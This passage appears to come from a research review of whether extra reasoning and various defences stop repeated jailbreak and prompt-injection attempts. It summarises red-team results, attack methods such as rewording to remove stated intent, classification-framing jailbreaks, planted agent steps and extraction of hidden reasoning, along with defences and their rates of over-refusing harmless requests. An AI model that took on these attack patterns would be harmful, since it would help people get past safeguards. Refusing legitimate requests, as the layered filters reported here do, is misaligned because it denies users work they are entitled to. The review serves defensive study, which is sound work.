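The closest direct measurement is about choices rather than refusals. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 285 small emergencies in which an animal or person is at little risk and an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. Four human raters chose the object in every emergency.

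Each model answered every prompt four times at each of its effort settings. The table compares the lowest and highest settings for five models. The last column, calculated from the second, shows how often all four answers would agree if every prompt had the same chance of a person-or-animal-first choice.

| Model | Person or animal first | All four answers agree | Agreement expected from the average alone |
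|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% → 3% | 92% → 92% | 24% → 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% → 7% | 65% → 90% | 54% → 74% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% → 5% | 25% → 84% | 14% → 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 28% | 31% → 54% | 13% → 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% → 8% | 88% → 85% | 74% → 73% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of reasoning changing a model's choices without making them more consistent. Its answers disagreed on 22 of the 285 prompts both with no reasoning and with maximum reasoning. With no reasoning, it also put the person or animal first every time on about 77 other prompts, but with maximum reasoning it did so on none. At the settings in between, its answers were sometimes slightly less consistent.

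MiniMax M3's answers agreed on 84% of prompts at the higher reasoning setting, up from 25%. Its average rate of choosing the object would by itself predict 81%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the model choosing the object on almost every prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers agreed on 90% of prompts, compared with the 74% predicted from its average, which suggests that its choices on individual prompts also became more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5's consistency hardly changed.

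If the human raters were right, the shift towards the object was an improvement. Testing whether it came from better judgment would also require results at each effort setting on prompts where the person or animal is in real danger. Li and colleagues included ten such prompts, on which the models nearly always chose correctly at the lowest effort, but compared effort settings only on the main set.

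The same study gives further evidence that single sentences in a trace affect the outcome. The researchers inserted one sentence into partly written traces from four open models, then let each model continue. The models put a person or animal first 19 to 38 percentage points more often after a sentence stating that living beings take priority over property than after a neutral sentence of the same length. A reminder of the physical facts reduced the share of such choices by at most 5 points.

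Later reasoning also seems to matter more here than it did for refusals. On eight scenes chosen because models often put the person or animal first, Qwen3.5-27B did so in 66% of its completed traces. When the researchers stopped the same traces after 64, 128 or 256 tokens and asked for an answer, it did so in only 28% to 38%. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from 32 traces on eight selected scenes, but it is a reason not to assume that the opening of a trace always determines the answer.

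### Moral verdicts and a habit of choosing B

Two other studies turned reasoning on and off in recent models, again without testing refusals. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times in each mode. The three verdicts disagreed on at most seven scenarios in any mode, so there was little inconsistency for reasoning to remove. Reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on up to 9% for the other three models.

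However, providers' reasoning settings produce very different amounts of reasoning. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per reply, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B, so Claude's stability may only reflect how little it reasoned.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show how a test of consistency can mislead. They gave models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labelled A and B, and swapped the labels in half of the 40 attempts at each dilemma. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 chose B in all 40 attempts, even though B referred to a different option after the swap. Pooled by option, these attempts look like an even split by an undecided model, but the position of the options predicts every choice.

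Opus tended to choose by the position of the options on 39% of the dilemmas when it answered through the developer interface without reasoning, and on 22% with reasoning. Its choices were no more consistent overall, scoring 0.66 without reasoning and 0.64 with it on a scale from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (the same choice every time). Reasoning apparently replaced some choices based on position with choices based on content, an improvement that the overall score does not reflect.

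### Consistent mistakes and long traces

Greater consistency can also be a sign of failure. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers added a misleading passage to some questions from a graduate economics exam, and 37 of 38 models became less accurate. Models without a reasoning mode also became slightly more consistent, because they repeated the same wrong answer. Models that reason by default gave more varied answers. Reasoning didn't protect their accuracy, but a tester who repeated the question would have had a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

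In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, a different result each time. They sampled at least 30 answers per question on tests with known answers. A larger reasoning budget on difficult science questions slightly reduced the share of error due to variance in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The length of individual traces had a larger effect, and in the opposite direction. For each question, the team compared answers that followed unusually long traces with those that followed short ones. Accuracy was similar, but variance accounted for considerably more of the error after long traces. Indecision may cause long traces rather than result from them, which would explain why a larger budget doesn't increase variance's share of the error in the same way. If refusals behave this way too, an unusually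 long trace on a borderline request would suggest that another attempt might produce the opposite decision.

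## Whether more reasoning compute stops repeated attempts

Someone who can keep asking needs the model to comply only once. To stop that person, extra reasoning has to bring p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, almost to zero.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large test of whether more reasoning compute can stop repeated attempts. The OpenAI team attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and changed only how much reasoning they requested. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

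### Tasks with one right answer

In the simplest tests, the prompt contained an instruction to ignore any text between two tags, followed by a problem such as adding two numbers. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and used it to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Each problem has one right answer and the instruction is unambiguous, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded.

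One attack filled the tagged space with examples of the wrong behaviour. Adding examples made it more successful, but for any fixed number of them, its success rate approached zero as the model reasoned longer. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose with compute before it fell, probably because a model that hardly reasons can't carry out the attacker's instruction.

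The team also hid instructions in a web page that told the model to output a particular word. In most settings, more compute reduced the attack's success rate to zero. More compute also helped on a set of unambiguous rules from OpenAI's policy. It usually helped even against an attacker with access to the model's internals, although strong enough versions of that attack kept working.

### An automated attacker with 25 attempts

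The results were different for misuse prompts, which are questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark that ask for help with illicit or dangerous acts. Here the attacker was a program built around another reasoning model, and it had up to 25 attempts. It could reword the question in any way and received a description of how each failed attempt had gone. It consistently succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning compute.

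Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the judge and the policy. Many of the questions seek information that has both harmless and harmful uses. Early on, the attacker tries to remove the stated bad intent, and answering the question that remains may not violate the policy. But the judge scores the answer against the original question. In a related test, the team put a question about getting away with plagiarism into the past tense. The model described how people used to plagiarise, and the judge counted this as help with wrongdoing, although the researchers found nothing illegal in the reply.

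Another of their experiments supports this account. They combined 60 StrongREJECT questions with 35 known jailbreaks, which the attacker could not adapt, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT's judge. Robustness rose almost steadily with compute, even when they counted only the worst tenth of the replies to each question. So the judge's scores can show a benefit from extra reasoning, and the freedom to reword probably matters. But the team illustrated the mismatch with examples and did not re-score every success against the policy, so some of the automated attacker's successes may have been real violations.

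A person with bad intentions can reword a question and get the same information. More reasoning can't prevent that if the policy permits the answer.

### Forty people attacking o1-preview

A separate campaign used human experts instead of the automated judge to assess replies. Forty red-teamers tried to make o1-preview violate OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They did not know which of five compute levels they were facing, and they continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The team then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

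| Compute level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Extra reasoning roughly doubled the work needed to find a violation. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so chance could easily shift it by a fifth. The three middle reasoning levels are therefore indistinguishable, but the difference between the lowest and highest is probably real.

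The results for reused prompts are harder to interpret because the levels were tested on different prompts. The team tested the lowest level on prompts that had worked at higher levels, and the highest level on prompts that had worked at lower ones. If a model that reasons more takes a stronger prompt to defeat, part of the fall from 36% to 19% comes from the prompts. The test also lacks a baseline, because the team did not retry prompts at the level where they had first worked. A baseline matters because successful prompts in the 2024 best-of-N experiment often failed when repeated on the same model at the same settings.

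These results suggest that more reasoning compute helps on realistic policies when people who know the policy do the judging. But even at the highest compute level, attackers succeeded after about 23 attempts on average.

### What a lower p is worth over fifty attempts

Suppose that extra reasoning lowers p for some request from 0.3 to 0.05. A person who gives up after three attempts now succeeds 14% of the time, down from 66%. But for someone who makes fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is still

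$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}\approx 0.92$$

If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker needs two attempts for an even chance of success when p is 0.3, and 14 when p is 0.05. A script can make the extra attempts in seconds. To keep the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts to 5%, p would have to fall to about 0.001, or 1/300 of 0.3.

The red-team figures give a similar result. If p stayed constant, an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest compute level would imply a p of about 9%, and 22.6 at the highest would imply 4.4%. Fifty attempts would then produce at least one success 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% at the highest. This is only a rough guide, because real red-teamers learn as they go.

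An average of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, can hide a much better outcome for the defender. If the average across requests falls from 0.3 to 0.05, every request may now have a p of 0.05, and fifty attempts would then succeed on 92% of them. But p may instead have dropped to zero for five requests in six and stayed at 0.3 for the sixth, and fifty attempts would then succeed on only 17%. Zhang and colleagues found something like the second pattern when they extended their best-of-N results on small open models beyond 100 attempts. So many requests had never succeeded that they added a group with a p of exactly zero to the forecasting formula.

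A tester who tries each request only once at each effort setting can't tell these cases apart. The tester needs the attack success rate within N attempts (ASR@N) at each setting, which few studies report.

### Small open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of OpenAI's work, using 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They held reasoning traces to set lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens by cutting off traces that ran over and making the model continue when it stopped early.

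Longer reasoning traces helped when the prompt contained an explicit rule. QwQ-32B ignored instructions hidden in a document about 35% of the time with the shortest traces and about 75% with the longest. When the task was to protect a secret in the prompt, its success rate rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer traces made almost no difference for plainly worded harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them regardless of trace length.

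Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are inherently ambiguous, which limits what reasoning can add. The flat line in OpenAI's results fits this explanation, but it fits at least two others equally well. One is that the first two tests put the rule in the prompt, whereas for harmful requests the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Another is that a model's decision may often be largely settled before the trace begins, as experiments on similar models found, which would leave a longer trace little to change.

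### When the attacker can see or steer the reasoning

The gains in small models depend on the attacker seeing only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning traces, as if an attacker could read them, and found that robustness fell with more reasoning. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of traces free of the injected content fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to under 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, the share of safe traces fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model.

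Their explanation uses the formula for repeated attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. If every token has at least a small chance p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that a trace of L tokens does so is at least

$$1-(1-p_*)^L$$

This lower bound approaches 1 as L grows. It assumes that every token carries some minimum risk, which may not be true once a model has settled on refusing. Also, not all unwanted text in a trace is dangerous. Wu and colleagues accept that a trace can discuss an injected instruction harmlessly if the final answer ignores it. But a password or a set of dangerous instructions in the trace causes harm as soon as the attacker reads it.

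Developers can hide a model's reasoning trace, but people who keep trying may get it anyway. In a Gray Swan contest, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

An attacker may also be able to change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Asking for more reasoning can help on average, but at every compute level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the reasoning trace was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. Those long traces seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops.

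### Whether robustness has to come first

More reasoning helped less in OpenAI's image tests. On the images with small changes designed to make a model misidentify them, a version of o1 was wrong 46% of the time with the least reasoning tested and 39% with the most.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra compute adds more robustness the more the attacked input resembles the model's training data. A model has to read an input correctly before it can apply a rule to it, so extra reasoning doesn't help if the model has misread an image.

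One study compared three related models that had no training, light training and heavy training on altered images. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on 200 altered images from 38.0% to 44.5% in the first model, from 56.0% to 65.5% in the second and from 62.0% to 73.0% in the third. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the study's standard. On its own, this is weak evidence that reasoning helps more after training, because with 200 images a gain of 6.5 points isn't clearly smaller than one of 9.5.

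Better evidence comes from a harder test, in which the attacker could see inside the model and adjust the image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. The researchers added a rule against the attack to the prompt and used more compute by repeating it. With five copies of the rule, the attacker needed 63 steps to beat the most robust model, up from 25 with no rule. For the least robust model, the steps needed rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. Repeating a rule isn't the same as reasoning about it, and none of these experiments involved refusals. If the hypothesis is right, though, reasoning should help little when an attack disguises a request so well that the model misunderstands it.

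### Harmful goals spread through a long document

Extra reasoning has a clearer benefit when the model must work out what someone is asking for. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. One version stated the request in a single place in a long document, while in the others the model had to combine pieces from different places to infer it. The final question was neutral in every version.

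With 64,000-token documents, the models gave safe responses 95% of the time when the request was stated outright and 42% of the time when they had to piece it together. The models could usually piece the request together. When the researchers split harmless goals in the same ways, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed at least 95% of them.

Two GPT-OSS models responded safely more often at higher reasoning effort. With documents of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B's safe responses rose from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. With documents of 64,000 tokens, the larger GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 12% to 40% to 63%.

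Fu and colleagues also sorted GPT-OSS-20B's responses by type of failure. At low effort, the model failed to recognise the combined request as harmful in 73% of cases, and this fell to 13% at high effort. Cases where it gave a warning but answered anyway fell from 20% to 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came from working out a fact, the goal of the combined request. AdvBench requests are plainly harmful, so once the model recognised the goal, the policy usually left little doubt about what to do.

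The safe rates somewhat overstate safety, because a response counted as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful goal. Even at high effort, about a quarter of the cases produced an unsafe response. Retrying the other cases would probably produce more unsafe responses, but the study did not test that.

### Clear rules and open cases

In all these studies, compute helps most when the model has to work out a fact or apply a clear rule, and least when the rule leaves the case open. Zaremba and colleagues list four things needed for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must separate instructions from other text, there must be a policy that settles what is allowed, the model must know that policy, and it must apply that policy to unfamiliar cases. They say their results concern only the last requirement.

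A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that a trace contains k independent readings of how far a request lies beyond what the policy allows, and the model refuses if their average is above zero. If the true distance is d and the typical error in one reading is σ, the chance of an answer is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\sqrt{k}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The table uses invented values of d/σ.

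| Readings in the trace | p, clearly forbidden (0.5) | p, almost on the line (0.05) | p, reworded and now allowed (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 48% | 69% |
| 4 | 16% | 46% | 84% |
| 16 | 2.3% | 42% | 98% |
| 64 | 0.003% | 34% | over 99.9% |

For the clearly forbidden request, enough reasoning stops repeated attempts. At least one of fifty attempts succeeds 68% of the time with 16 readings, but only 0.2% of the time with 64. For the request almost on the line, at least one of fifty succeeds practically every time even with 64 readings, and reducing the success rate of a single attempt to 0.003% would take 6,400. If the attacker finds a wording that the policy allows, more reasoning makes the model answer more reliably, as it should.

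Real traces don't consist of independent readings. Where the first sentence decides the outcome, k is effectively close to one and extra length adds nothing. A developer can also make a request less borderline without extra reasoning, by making the rule clearer. In September 2026, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation, improved its new model's handling of harmful requests.

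### Tests on 2026 models

The strongest challenge to this pattern comes from prompt injection, where the rule is clear: an agent should never obey instructions planted in the material it reads. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker against GPT-5.6 Terra and tried ten injections in each of 560 test cases, at three reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Attempts that succeeded | Cases with a success in ten attempts |
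|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Repeated attempts have rarely been measured at different levels of reasoning effort, and here effort made little difference. Both columns fell by about a tenth from low to high effort. On one of the three groups of tasks, individual attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort.

The attacker presented the planted step as part of the user's own task instead of contradicting the user. The model may have accepted this at the outset and then reasoned carefully about the wrong task, which would fit McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis. Yin and colleagues give examples that suggest this explanation, but they did not test it.

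The attacker's success depended far more on the model than on the effort setting. The same attacker succeeded in 69.6% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.9% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust of the three models. The attacker had practised on Luna and Terra but not on Sol, which probably exaggerates Sol's advantage.

For harmful requests, the effect of reasoning varies widely between models. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) tested one jailbreak that makes the model treat a harmful request as a classification exercise. They used 520 blatantly harmful AdvBench requests, with a single query for each.

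| Model | Success with less reasoning | Success with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.7% (none) | 0.2% (high effort) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% (off) | 76.3% (on) |
| GPT-5 | 33.7% (low effort) | about 51.5% (high effort) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% (off) | 95.2% (on) |

The policy is clear on nearly all of these requests, yet only GPT-OSS-20B came close to stopping the attack. Hoang and colleagues attribute this to its training, which taught it to recall safety rules in its reasoning trace. Qwen 3.6 also wrote long traces, of more than 2,400 tokens, but became much easier to attack. Reasoning seems to help only when the rule is clear and the model uses the extra tokens to apply it. The attack succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at every setting, but the model always used only about 120 reasoning tokens, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of compute.

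More reasoning effort doesn't protect GPT-OSS against every attack. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested three attacks aimed at the model's safety reasoning, and two succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. The third succeeded less often, but effort didn't affect its success rate either. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), an attack on GPT-5 mini succeeded on 76% of 50 requests at low effort and 68% at high effort, a difference of four requests that could be due to chance.

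Some recent models resist long series of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a broader Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate in Anthropic's September system card is 4.8%, so the two tests probably differ. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 injection attempts failed, and warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

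Neither result compares levels of reasoning, so neither shows that reasoning was the cause. The comparisons that do exist show either a small effect or more successful attacks with reasoning. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent with its safeguards on succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and never without it. It also reports that Opus 4.6 had extended thinking on in the graphical-interface test where repeated attacks usually succeeded eventually.

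## Which defences work against repeated attempts

If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer can lower that to about 10% by cutting either the chance per attempt (p) or the number of attempts (N) to a tenth. If every repeat gave the same result as the first attempt, the overall chance would be 1%. The developer can also make each success less useful to the attacker without changing the chance of success.

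### Screening prompts before they reach the model

Extra reasoning lowers p for some models and attacks. A more direct method is to put a filter in front of the model. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a second model, the evaluator, to decide whether each prompt could be dangerous to answer or was an attempt to trick the model. An evaluator's verdicts also vary between attempts, so it judged each prompt five times when the evaluator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 times when it was Llama 3 8B. Each "yes" counted as +2 and each "no" as −1, and the filter blocked the prompt if the total was positive, so two "yes" verdicts out of five were enough to block it.

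Both evaluators blocked all 1,045 successful best-of-N prompts that Hughes and colleagues published. The team also repeated the attack on Llama 3 8B, with 5,000 altered versions of each of 159 requests, and sampled 1,000 of the prompts that worked. The Claude evaluator blocked 99.9% of these and the Llama evaluator blocked 99.8%. Of 250 ordinary prompts, the Claude evaluator blocked none and the Llama evaluator blocked one, a question about how to meet women.

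So Llama 3 8B could recognise nearly all of the prompts it had answered as an assistant. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a garbled prompt has to stay readable to get a useful answer, so an evaluator can judge it too. The garbling may even help the evaluator, since Llama missed two of the 159 requests in that role when they were worded plainly.

They expect the filter to make the attack about 500 times harder, but an attacker can use a script to make many attempts. About 3.4% of the altered prompts worked on Llama 3 8B without the filter. If 0.2% of those got through the filter, p would be about 0.007% for an average request, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

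Most of the misses were requests for slanted articles on political or historical subjects. They included two of the three successful prompts that got past one evaluator or the other, and both of the plain requests that Llama missed. These are closer to borderline than most of the test set, so the filter may be weakest on the requests where the model is already least consistent.

The low rate of false alarms probably wouldn't hold for borderline requests either, and the 250 ordinary prompts don't test this. If the evaluator flags a legitimate request 30% of the time, a filter that collects five verdicts and blocks at two flags will block that request 47% of the time. Every user also has to wait while the evaluator writes out its reasoning for each verdict, though for Llama, 12 evaluations worked about as well as 25.

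Armstrong and colleagues tested the filter on prompts that an attacker had made without it, so nobody attacked the model and the filter together. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) came closer with a simpler filter, in which GPT-5.6 Luna judged each prompt once. They made up to 4,800 attempts at each of 35 harmful requests, varying the model-written text around the request. Most of the requests were chosen for being hard to get past a filter. The filter let at least one version through for 60% of the requests. The researchers didn't check whether a model would have answered, so the true success rate may be lower.

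### Training for the same decision across rewordings

A developer can also train the model itself to ignore irrelevant wording. At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected the model's own reply y to a plain request. They then wrapped the request in jailbreak text to make a new prompt x′, and trained the model to give the same reply by minimising

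$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Because the model supplies its own target replies, the developer doesn't have to rewrite a set of examples whenever the policy changes.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, this training reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The trained model answered an average of 75.5% of the requests in two test sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. A gentler version trains the model's hidden states to match instead of its replies. With that version, the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, but jailbreaks still worked 38.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for the version that matches replies. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix the over-refusal,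 which is plausible, but they didn't try it.

The method assumes that the model already makes the right decision on the plain request. For the jailbreak experiments, the team kept only examples where the model had refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one. A borderline request gives no such clear target. If the model answers the plain request with probability 0.3, three in ten of the target replies will be answers, and training will push every other wording towards 0.3. The wording would then affect the decision less, but the decision would still be just as random.

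That would still slow an attacker down. In the earlier example, p was 1 in 10,000 for the plain wording and 0.4 for one in every 500 altered versions. With a thousand varied attempts, the chance of at least one success is 59%. If training gave every version the plain wording's p, that chance would fall to about 10%.

Irpan and colleagues did not measure success over repeated attempts, and the 2.9% figure can't substitute for that measurement because an average doesn't show how the remaining successes are spread over the requests. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can also worsen misbehaviour that a model already had.

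Resistance to repeated attempts also depends on how evenly training protects different requests. *Escaping Alignment* compares models with the same average resistance and finds that the one with more variation between requests is weaker against short attacks but stronger against long ones. Attackers succeed early on its least protected requests but need a very large number of attempts on its most protected ones. A developer may therefore have to choose between better protection at ten attempts and better protection at 10,000.

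### Lower temperature and reproducible replies

Resending the same prompt relies on the randomness of sampling. At temperature zero, with software that makes the arithmetic reproducible, every repeat gets the same reply, so a hundred attempts achieve no more than one. Without that software, rounding still flips a few decisions. The drawbacks are slower replies and less variety for everyone. The teacher, whose request has a p of 0.3, is refused every time, while a request with a p of 0.6 is answered every time.

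Attackers can get around temperature-zero sampling by rewording the request, because the randomness then comes from their choice of words instead of the model's sampling. If one in 500 altered versions makes a harmful answer the model's most likely reply, each new version has a 1 in 500 chance of working, even though the model doesn't sample randomly. This is why best-of-N attacks with varied prompts still worked at temperature zero.

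Biroli found evidence inside a small Qwen model that each version of a request has its own chance of success. Using only the hidden state at the end of the altered prompt, a simple statistical model could account for 69% of the variation in how strongly the Qwen model resisted giving a harmful reply to different versions of a request. Rewording a prompt therefore changes the attacker's chance of success before the model begins its reply.

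Moderately lowering the temperature does little against such an attack. In Biroli's model, only part of the barrier to a harmful answer depends on temperature, and the size of that part varies between language models. With the values fitted to a typical request, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the average p by about 47% for Llama 3.1 8B and 22% for Gemma 2 9B. An attacker could offset the larger cut by making about twice as many attempts.

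### A majority vote over several replies

Voting makes decisions more predictable without setting the temperature to zero. The system draws several replies in private, counts how many of them answer the request, and shows the user a reply from the larger group. With five replies, the chance that the user gets an answer is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each sample has a probability p of 0.1 of answering the request, the chance that a majority of five samples answer is about 0.9% (0.0081 for exactly three, 0.00045 for four and 0.00001 for five). If p is 0.6, the chance is about 68%. Voting makes the model's more likely decision even more likely, so it helps only when that decision is right.

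The last column of the table shows a stricter rule, under which the user gets an answer only if all five replies answer the request.

| Chance that one reply answers | Majority of five | All five must answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

A majority vote helps ordinary users when the policy allows a request and the model usually answers it. At a p of 0.95, it cuts over-refusals from 5% to 0.1%, while the stricter rule raises them to 23%. For the worksheet, though, even a majority vote lowers teachers' chance of getting the verse from 30% to 16%.

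The majority vote works well against an attacker who repeats one prompt when p is small. When p is 0.1, an attacker who makes fifty attempts succeeds at least once 35% of the time with the vote and 99.5% of the time without it. When p is 0.3, the attacker almost always succeeds, with or without the vote.

The vote does much less against varied prompts, because all five replies come from the same prompt, and a prompt that makes the model more likely to answer affects all of them. In the earlier example of a request with one vulnerable version in 500, the vote makes the ordinary versions practically hopeless for the attacker, but the rare version still gets an answer 32% of the time. The average p falls only from 0.0009 to about 0.0006, so the attacker needs about 40% more attempts.

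The system could instead vote over altered copies of the prompt, so that the ordinary copies outvote a rare one that gets a different verdict. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that even when all n votes agree, the true share of copies with that verdict can be as low as 0.025^(1/n), at 95% confidence. This bound is 0.48 for five votes and 0.54 for six, so at least six unanimous votes are needed to establish that most copies would get the same verdict.

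Defenders can also sample extra replies to detect jailbreaks. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) proposes treating an exchange as unsafe if any of several sampled replies is harmful. With five replies and a perfect judge, this would catch a prompt with a p of 0.1 about 41% of the time. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would stop about 5% of harmless exchanges. The study found diminishing returns, with much of the increase in detected jailbreaks coming from the first few extra replies.

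When many safeguards each have a veto, they refuse many harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) combined seven safeguards, including a vote over altered copies. Tested separately, the seven refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts between them, and five did nothing to reduce successful attacks. Running together, they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused. They also refused 398 of 400 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts from OR-Bench.

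Drawing five replies also takes about five times the computation, though a server can limit the delay by drawing them at the same time. No one seems to have published a test of how well voting defends a current model against thousands of varied attempts, so the calculations above are the best guide.

### Limiting and detecting repeated attempts

A limit on N works no matter what the attacker changes between attempts, as long as the system counts every attempt. It works best when p is already low. If a filter has reduced p from 0.01 to 0.00002, a limit of 100 attempts keeps the chance of success to 0.2%. A daily limit only slows the attacker down, because at 100 attempts a day they can still make 10,000 in a little over three months.

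A low limit on all messages would also restrict ordinary users, who send a lot of them. A developer can instead count only refused requests, or requests that resemble one another, towards the limit, but then a teacher who rephrases after a refusal looks like an attacker. Someone can also stay under a per-account limit by spreading attempts over many accounts.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a detector that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and has a model read them together. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for user histories. The team was looking for harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts, which are harder to spot than repeated requests, so the detector might do better against resampling.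 To use the detector, the developer has to store people's prompts and trace each one to the right person.

Sabolić and colleagues tested a system that compares prompts across all users, regardless of account. It converts each prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar prompts. When a group reaches five different prompts, a second model checks whether a sample of them looks like an attack. If it does, the system blocks every later prompt that falls into the group.

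| | Single-prompt filter | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N attack, requests that got through | 60% | 11% |
| Attack that rewrites after each failure | 80% | 9% |
| Ordinary prompts blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

The grouping stopped most of the attacks but blocked ten times as many ordinary prompts, because a harmless prompt can fall into a group that the system has already blocked. A looser definition of "similar" blocks more harmless prompts, while a stricter one splits an attack into groups too small to notice. The true share of ordinary prompts blocked is probably higher than 3.5%, because Sabolić and colleagues removed borderline prompts from their ordinary traffic. The system also doesn't count exact repeats as new prompts, so it would need a separate counter to catch someone resending the same words. Attackers who adapted to the system got past it for nearly all of the requests.

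The design comes from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They built it to catch cyberattacks divided among many accounts, and in simulated traffic it detected them about 30% earlier than a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. It added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, since it rarely calls the model that compares conversations. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

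Comparing prompts across accounts reduces everyone's privacy, because the service has to keep a record of what people write and sometimes use a model to process one person's prompts together with strangers' prompts. Neither study measured what users would think of this, and both used public or simulated traffic instead of a real service's.

None of these limits applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A person with their own copy can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, choose the temperature, and leave out any filter or vote. Only the protection that comes from training stays with the model, and further training can weaken it.

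### Partial answers in place of refusals

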